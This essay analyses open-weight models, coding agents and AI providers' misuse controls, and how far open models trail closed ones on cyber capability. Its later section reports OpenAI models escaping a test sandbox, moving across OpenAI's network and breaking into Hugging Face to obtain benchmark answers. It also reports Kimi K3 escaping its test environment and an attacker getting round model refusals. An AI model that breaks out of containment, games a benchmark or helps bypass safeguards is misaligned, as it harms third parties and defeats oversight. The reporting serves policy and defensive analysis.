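# Open-weight models and coding agents as a way around AI providers' misuse controls, and how far they trail the frontier

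## Open-weight models, coding agents and the controls a provider can apply

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets other people use the model only through a service it controls. The distinction now matters for security because language models have become good enough at coding to find and exploit flaws in software. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse requests for help breaking into computers, watch for customers who keep asking, and close their accounts, but it can do very little about someone who has downloaded a model.

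How much that matters depends largely on how good the downloadable models are. Most recent estimates put the best of them months behind the best closed models. Open models are also widely used, accounting for about 20% of AI usage by volume of text but only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

### Weights and degrees of openness

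A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights until the program predicts text well, so the file holds what the model has learned. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, put the download for V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, at 865 gigabytes for 1.6 trillion weights. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion weights, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its weights at any one step, which cuts the arithmetic, but the hardware still has to hold the whole file. Running a model this large therefore requires buying or renting a server full of specialised chips.

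Open source, as programmers use the term, requires more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, expects an open-source AI system to come with its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. With the weights alone, a user can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or find out what data it was trained on. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, which the Initiative held was not truly open source because its licence barred commercial reuse.

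In May, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed a scale with four grades. The top two require the training code and either the full training data or a detailed account of it. The third grade, "Open Weights", requires the weights and the code to run the model, under a licence that doesn't restrict use. The lowest, "Weights Available", is for models whose licence restricts use, for instance commercial use. V4-Pro has the permissive MIT licence. Çelebi reported in *Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 open model with strong coding performance* (2026) that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the same licence. Kimi K3 has a custom licence, and TechInformed reports that certain businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. That restriction would put K3 in the lowest grade.

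These grades hardly matter for misuse as long as the weights can be downloaded. Moonshot's conditions exempt internal use, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

### From a model to a coding agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A coding agent combines a language model with software, called a harness, that lets it read and write files, run commands and work through many steps. The harness sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. If the model replies with a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the record so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, reports that Z.ai allowed 600 turns of this loop and ten hours per task when it tested the model on Terminal-Bench 3.0,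 a set of programming tasks.

Harnesses and models are separate products, and people mix them freely. Claude Code is the harness that the American company Anthropic makes for its own Claude models, yet Z.ai ran many of GLM-5.3's tests in it. DeepSeek (2026) advertises V4 as working with Claude Code and two other harnesses, OpenClaw and OpenCode. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model may score higher or lower in a different harness. The service that runs the model applies most misuse controls. If someone uses GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, the requests go to whichever computer runs GLM-5.3 and do not pass through the classifiers that screen requests to Claude.

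### Three ways of using a model

The most familiar way to use a model is through its developer's app or API (a connection over which other software sends requests). Every request then goes to the developer's servers, and every answer comes from them. People can use open-weight models this way too. Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to models whose weights they also give away.

People can also reach a model through another company that hosts it. A company hosts a closed model by arrangement with the developer, who can attach conditions. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot as platforms offering Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Anthropic requires all traffic to its most capable class of models to be kept for 30 days, on other companies' platforms as well as its own. A company can host an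 MIT-licensed open-weight model without any arrangement with the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used hosts other than the developers when it examined GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Users can run the model on machines they own or rent only if they have its weights. No AI company then handles the requests.

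### The controls, and where each of them works

In June, Anthropic launched one model in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 is open to general customers, while Claude Mythos 5 is restricted to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse, screen requests to Fable 5. If they flag a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (training one model on another's outputs), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reports that the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledges that they flag some harmless requests. It also stores traffic, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests. After the launch, Anthropic suspended all access to both models and later restored it.

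OpenAI similarly gives vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, provided they secure their accounts against phishing. Safeguards still block activities such as credential theft and malware deployment.

None of these controls is completely reliable. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which would get past the safeguards on any topic, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. That is a reasonable aim for a company that can monitor traffic and update its safeguards, but a provider can do neither for a model running on someone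 else's computer.

For a closed model, the developer can apply every control on its own service and can write them into its agreements with hosts, and there is no third route unless the weights leak. An open-weight model is a different matter:

| Control | Through the developer | Through another host | On one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Works | Works, unless the host serves an altered copy | Works until someone removes it |
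| Classifiers on requests and answers | Works | Only if the host runs its own | Does not work |
| Monitoring and stored records | Works | Only the host has the records | Does not work |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Works | Only if the host insists on them | Does not work |
| Account bans | Works | Covers that one host | Does not work |
| Withdrawal of the model | Works | One host can stop while others carry on | Does not work |

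The controls in the middle column are weaker than they look, because a user banned by one host can try another. In the last column, only trained refusals remain after download, and AISI describes them as "often easily reversible with access to the weights". A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can withdraw the model from its own service, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

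### Why a good programmer is also a capable attacker

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it behave in a way its makers did not intend. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the makers' fix, which protects users only once they have installed it. A flaw is called a zero-day while the makers have had no chance to fix it, and an N-day once it is publicly known.

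Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and an attack usually needs both. The distinction matters when judging models, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows in its assessment of Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's main worry in testing Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those blocks into a complete attack. A published patch can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

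Attacking a large program is mostly ordinary programming, and involves much the same work as repairing one: reading unfamiliar code, working out how it handles unexpected input, changing something, running it and trying again. KrASIA gives this as a likely reason why Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber skills "emergent". Z.ai says they appeared as it trained the model on longer and more varied software work. Anthropic similarly attributed Mythos Preview's abilities to general gains in reasoning and understanding code, according to a summary of its announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026).

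Z.ai's own figures are consistent with this account. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model, so every difference between them comes from post-training, the training that follows the first long pass over text. GLM-5.3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test (66.9 against 46.2), on CyberGym, which tests the discovery of vulnerabilities (84.5 against 77.2), and on ExploitBench, which grades progress towards a working exploit (54.4 against 24.4). These gains do not prove that one skill produced the other. Z.ai uses the word "emergent", but outsiders cannot check that claim from the weights, which come without a record of the training. If the skills overlap as closely as the two companies say, though, a developer will find it hard to publish a model that is strong at programming but not at cyberattacks.

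Testers measure these skills mainly with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. A narrow task calls for a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to complete a whole chain of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for commands that would set off alarms in a real company. Success on a range is therefore much better evidence of what a model could do against a small, badly protected organisation than against a bank. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on such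 multi-step simulations.

According to TechInformed, American and British government testers switched off the system-level safeguards on American closed models when comparing them with Kimi K3. The scores therefore reflect raw capabilities, and an ordinary customer of the closed models would get less help with an attack than the scores indicate.

### The models and their dates

An open-weight model can have two release dates: the day the provider's own service first offers it and the day its weights are published. Fortune (2026) covered the launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July, when only Moonshot's own service offered it. The weights followed on 27 July, and for the eleven days in between Moonshot could apply every control in the table above. Kimi K3.1 Pro went through the same two stages in the autumn. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot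 AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026) put the expected release around 28 August, and the weights are now public. DeepSeek opened access to V4-Pro and published its weights on the same day in April, a day after OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). An estimate of the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, can shift by up to two weeks depending on whether it uses the date a model is announced or the date its weights are published.

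The closed models in the last three rows are the ones that *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compared with Moonshot's newest model on the day it was released. Some of these closed models have since had successors.

| Model | Developer | Type | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | November 2025 | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | February 2026 | AISI |
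| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, selected partners only | 7 April 2026 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 23 April 2026 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight | 24 April 2026 (access and weights) | DeepSeek |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Closed; Mythos 5 for selected partners only | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 16 June 2026 | Çelebi |
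| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Access 16 July 2026, weights 27 July | Fortune; Willison |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | Access 14 August 2026, weights due about 28 August | Axios; DataNorth |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Access 23 October 2026, weights by 5 November | Willison; TechNode |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Closed | Available by 23 October 2026 | Willison |
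| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | Available by 23 October 2026 | Willison |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | Available by 23 October 2026 | Willison |

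## The argument that a company can only control its own models

Many people who work on AI policy conclude that a company can delay the misuse of a capability but cannot prevent it, because its controls apply only on its own servers and anyone it turns away can wait for an open-weight model that does the same job. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that most "notions of AI policy and AI safety rest on control", by which he means control over a few companies that can filter requests and check who their customers are. He thinks the release of models like Kimi K3 completely changes this.

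### The premises and what follows from them

The argument has four premises:

1. A company's controls act through access. Apart from refusals trained into the model, they work only on requests that reach a computer the company runs, or one that a host runs on its terms.
2. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
3. Some months after a closed model first reaches a given level of capability, an open-weight model reaches it too.
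4. People who want to misuse that capability, and whom the controls stop, will switch to the open-weight model.

The claims about access and recall are close to plain facts about the technology. The claim that open models catch up describes the last few years. AISI put the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's AI testing centre, agrees with the lower figure. The pattern would end if the companies behind the best open-weight models started keeping their weights private. The claim about switching concerns how people behave and has the least evidence.

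While only closed models have a given capability, an attacker who wants it has to get past a provider's controls. Once an open-weight model reaches the same capability, the attacker can use that instead. Perfect controls would therefore delay misuse by the lag between the closed and open-weight models, and imperfect controls would delay it by less. Even the strictest controls can fail. The Week's *AI arms race* reported that Anthropic was investigating how a group of users gained "unauthorised access" to the restricted Mythos Preview through an outside vendor.

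This conclusion applies to only one capability at a time. When an open-weight model matches today's best closed models, newer closed models will probably have further capabilities, which their providers' controls will cover. As long as open-weight models lag, some capabilities will be available only under controls, though none will stay that way. The conclusion also covers only controls on closed models. Governments or developers might limit the release of weights, or defenders might make the capability less useful to attackers.

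A restriction that only delays attackers can still prevent some attacks permanently. If defenders find a flaw during the delay and users install the fix, an attacker who gets a capable model later can't use that flaw against those users.

### How a capability spreads after it first appears

The lag could be an accident of the current market, in which a few mostly Chinese companies happen to give their best work away. However, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a reason to expect capabilities to spread even if nobody published weights. Their model relates a system's performance, *p*, to the money its developer invests in computing power for training, *i*:

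*p = f(i)*

The function *f* combines how much computation a dollar buys with how much performance a developer gets from that computation. Both increase over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The same investment therefore buys more performance each year, so *f* is greater at time *t + 1* than at time *t* for any given *i*.

As a result, a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can train a model that reaches it. The paper calls this the access effect. Anyone who keeps investing the same amount also gets a better model, which is the performance effect. The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth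 of the cost.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the result with three kinds of developer and a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some threshold. A large laboratory reaches X first. As efficiency improves further, a company with a moderate budget can reach it, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the laboratory has gone well beyond X. In their model, then, any fixed capability will spread, and the biggest investors will tend to stay ahead.

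Frontier developers may lose that lead where extra performance stops being useful, because others can then catch up. This exception may matter a good deal for crime. If breaking into a badly protected small business's systems takes only a certain amount of skill, a model with that much skill is enough, and further improvements in the best closed model make little difference to the attacker.

The simplest form of the model assumes that everyone uses only AI systems they trained themselves. Publishing weights breaks that assumption and causes what Pilz and colleagues call the "immediate, irreversible diffusion of the model's capabilities". Individuals then get Capability X on the day of publication, when they would otherwise have been the last to afford training it. Stealing a closed model's weights would do the same for the thief. Other complications help the leaders, who have raised their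 spending faster than everyone else and stopped publishing many of their algorithmic advances. The paper does not estimate how steep any of these curves are, so it supports the general claim that capabilities spread but doesn't show whether the lag should be five months or five years.

The paper calls the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people the "critical period", and says developers and governments should use it to build defences. It adds that defence may fail even with a better model if the capability heavily favours attackers or the leaders' advantage is small. Defenders may also need legal permission, for instance to let defensive software act inside sensitive networks without waiting for a human.

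In 2025 Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* based a policy on the same interval. Toner opposes trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. She distinguishes frontier targets, such as knowing how fast the best systems are improving, from fixed-capability targets, such as stopping novices from hacking the power grid. A government can pursue a frontier target by watching the few places with enough chips to train the best systems. For a fixed-capability target, it would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success, because the cost of reaching a fixed capability keeps falling.

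Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. Real nuclear controls never faced that problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute also makes the nuclear comparison, arguing that nonproliferation was very costly but at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

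Toner writes that a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. AISI's shorter interval of four to seven months is the time it takes for someone to publish a comparable model, which may still need a server full of specialised chips. An attacker who can rent a server, or find a hosting company with few requirements, therefore has to wait only months, but may have to wait years to run a comparable model on a laptop.

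She proposes instead treating the interval as an "adaptation buffer", which starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. She suggests using it to help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, to get new capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and to plan for recovery from major attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued more generally that adaptation is needed alongside limits on what AI systems can do.

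The buffer can be longer than the lag, because a good forecast may come before any model has the capability. It can also be shorter because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, developers may not notice a dangerous capability until the model is already in wide use. Toner would lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and modest delays to open release, and she thinks it is valuable that developers currently keep frontier models private for a while. She is far from sure that this will be enough. Infrastructure operators may take too long to adapt, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without the release of a new model.

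### Whether restricting closed models is moot or buys a head start

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Tom Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an issue of the Risky Business newsletter, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these capabilities from criminals. He agreed, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and private ones, and to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desk.

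Uren did not think that open models had caught up with closed ones. He cited an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, which found that it was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models one or two months older, but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. He based his argument on how little most attackers need: "Straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore." He also doubted that guardrails could work well even on closed models, because a criminal's request can look exactly like one from a company's own security tester, differing only in the user's intent.

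The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that restriction does harm. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it. If companies keep their best models from most defenders, much of this advantage is lost, while attackers can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind. Saxe would make frontier cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

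Anthropic and AISI think the months before open-weight models catch up are useful to defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that limiting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders gave them "a head start before malicious actors had access to similarly capable models". Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for them. Anthropic never expected the restriction to hold for long, and by late September Fasano and colleagues judged that such models "have now arrived", in the form of GLM-5.3. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea that closed models are safer, but AISI, which has no models to sell, also describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed systems.

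Z.ai, an open-weight developer, has tried the same thing on a small scale. It gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks it held back the model's weights, according to Axios.

Uren and AISI both want organisations to improve their security soon, but they differ over whether restricting access for a few months is worthwhile. That depends on how much the chosen defenders can fix in that time and how much everyone else loses by going without the best tools. Uren's argument is most convincing for ordinary crime, where a mediocre model is good enough. It is much weaker for very new capabilities, such as Mythos Preview's ability to build sophisticated exploits by itself, because no open-weight model had an equivalent when he wrote.

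Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, gave a different reason for thinking the restriction mattered little. He argued in the autumn that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached the same capability threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and not much had visibly changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might undersell an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry.

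GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about the effects of a Mythos leak in April. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months when GLM-5.3's weights came out. If little happened in September, that may be partly because of what they had fixed since April, and they would have had no such head start if Mythos had leaked then.

### Whether misusers would switch

Controls on closed models are pointless only if nearly everyone they stop goes on to do the same harm with an open-weight model. If only some people do, the controls will keep preventing some misuse even after open models catch up. The share who switch is hard to estimate, because people who run a model privately leave no record with any provider, and those who give up leave hardly any record at all.

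Cost is unlikely to deter many people. AISI found that one long attempt at its cyber ranges, using 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Many harnesses work with several models, so an attacker may be able to keep the same tools. The open models' safeguards are also easier to bypass. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude.

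The loss of quality is a better reason for attackers not to switch to an open-weight model. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 at turning known flaws into working attacks. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. In Z.ai's timed test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks after two hours and Mythos 5 had finished 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so GLM-5.3 also gained less from the extra time. Clark suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than their benchmark scores suggest. If so, this would matter more to an attacker working on an unfamiliar network than to a tester.

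These figures overstate what most attackers would give up, though, since few could get access to Mythos 5. An ordinary criminal chooses between GLM-5.3 and a closed model behind classifiers, and the open model may well be better for attack work.

Effort matters most to the least skilled people, who may be unable to set up their own server and would have to rely on a host that can ban them. Highly skilled groups could run a server but may not need the model. Saxe observes that a well-resourced team can already break into almost any organisation with traditional techniques, and that attackers haven't transformed their operations even though they have had AI tools for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) for years. The switching premise is most plausible for people in between, who are skilled enough to run a model or find a suitable host but could still use a model's help.

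Uren describes a young man with poor operational security who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the case from a copy of his working directory. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got round all of them. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. He is probably right, but the case also suggests that people don't leave a convenient service until its controls get in their way. Closed providers have since tightened their safeguards, which should stop more attackers but also push more of them to switch to open-weight models.

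When attackers switch to an open-weight model, the provider can no longer see what they do. Saxe notes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic has published accounts of hackers working semi-autonomously with Claude, including what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Anthropic could write those accounts because the requests passed through its servers. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on rented machines, no AI company would have had the records, and other defenders might have learned of the methods much later.

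This strengthens Saxe's case for wide access with monitoring. If attackers avoid closed models because companies monitor their use, widening access to those models mostly helps defenders. If attackers use them anyway, companies can catch them. But monitoring is worth preserving only if the provider recognises attacks, and the OALABS case weakens the second point because ten flags in more than 1,000 sessions did not stop the attacker.

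### How a rival's release can loosen a company's own rules

If misusers do switch models, a company's safeguards on a capability prevent much less misuse once a rival has released the same capability without them. OpenAI included this reasoning in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

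Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this sentence soon afterwards. One objection to such clauses is that if every company may relax its safeguards in response to the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them, and each relaxation gives the next company an excuse to do the same. An open-weight release makes this worse because it is permanent, so a company that loosened its rules in response would have no obvious occasion to tighten them again.

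OpenAI's reply is that it would adjust its safeguards only under certain conditions. It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The requirement to go public is the most useful of these, since outsiders could hold the company to it. The test of overall risk is not very demanding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Once an equally capable model is freely available without safeguards, OpenAI could fairly easily argue that a second one adds little to a risk of that size. The promise to stay more protective presumably means more protective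 than the rival, which would be easy to achieve if the rival had no effective safeguards.

OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. A critical review of the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded on broader grounds that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The review also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to "Critical" capabilities, the framework's highest level.

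In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company said it was rewriting the document. The announcement came after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and after signs that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI applied the existing framework and required stronger safeguards.

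GLM-5.3's weights had been due only days earlier, and Anthropic's researchers judged that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. This appeared to be the situation the clause describes, but OpenAI still tightened its rules for Astra. It had little reason not to, because no rival had released a comparable model without safeguards. A harder test will come when an open-weight model reaches Astra's level. If the lag stays at four to seven months, that would happen in the first half of 2027, although AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

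## The case for releasing weights and the case for limiting release

If controls on closed models only delay misuse, a lot depends on whether developers publish the weights of capable models. On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a group of American technology companies urged their government not to obstruct open-weight releases. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend even though they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

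The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think the benefits outweigh these problems. Many of them sell chips, computing or software for running open models, so they have a commercial stake in open release, as Anthropic has in limiting it.

### What people gain from published weights

The simplest benefit of open weights is privacy, because a bank or hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to an AI company. It can also adapt the model to its work and use a small, cheap one where that is good enough. Even people who use an open model through its developer's service may save money. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts the price of GLM-5.2 at as little as a quarter of the price of comparable closed models.

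A downloaded model also can't be taken away, which became a practical advantage in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on 1 July.

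The order showed customers abroad that a government could cut off their access. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI is subject to the same government. Critics, including security researchers and executives at Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, called the restriction "dangerous" because it took tools away from defenders, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). Four days after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no government can switch off, and that permanence benefits criminals as much as anyone else.

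Releasing weights also helps researchers, who can then look inside a model, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments without asking its developer. The letter's signatories expect this scrutiny to make AI safer, as they believe it did for open-source software. The comparison is limited, because a programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Users of open-source software also want fixes and install them, whereas an attacker has no reason to replace an old model with a new version that refuses more requests.

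The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Open models seem good enough for a lot of defensive work. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai later reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. This is the company's own count, and it does not show how many of the flaws were serious or have been fixed. Z.ai could also have searched these projects without publishing the weights, either by itself or by giving access to chosen partners. Publishing the weights lets the maintainers of any other project run similar searches without waiting for an invitation, but it also lets attackers run them.

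### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open models most often cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark by University of California, Berkeley researchers that measures attack skills. OpenAI (2026) says it used versions that refused less, and left off the usual classifiers, to measure the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct internet connection and could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved across OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's answers, and broke in to get them.

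OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services.

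At Hugging Face, the models stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent the log to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked it. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

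The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own servers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the days they would have expected. The attackers' data and the credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing which model had attacked it, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

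Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis that followed detection of the attack, so some coverage overstated its role. Wei (2026), for example, called it the "unlikely rescuer" in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. The incident still shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can lock out a victim during an emergency, and that a model some months behind the frontier can do the analysis instead.

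The incident is weaker evidence that defenders need published weights. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. If it had done so earlier, Hugging Face could probably have used a more permissive closed model to read the log, although that would have sent the stolen credentials to another company. Enrolling takes foresight, but so does following Hugging Face's own advice to have a capable model tested and ready on your own machines before an attack. Hugging Face also had the servers and specialists to run GLM-5.2 at short notice, which most victims lack.

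The case is also weak evidence of how well closed models' controls stop criminals, because OpenAI had turned those controls down itself. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case does support a different claim in the industry letter, that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. A company can lose control of a dangerous model during testing, whether or not it plans to release the weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that security researchers found Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

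### Counting only the risk that a release adds

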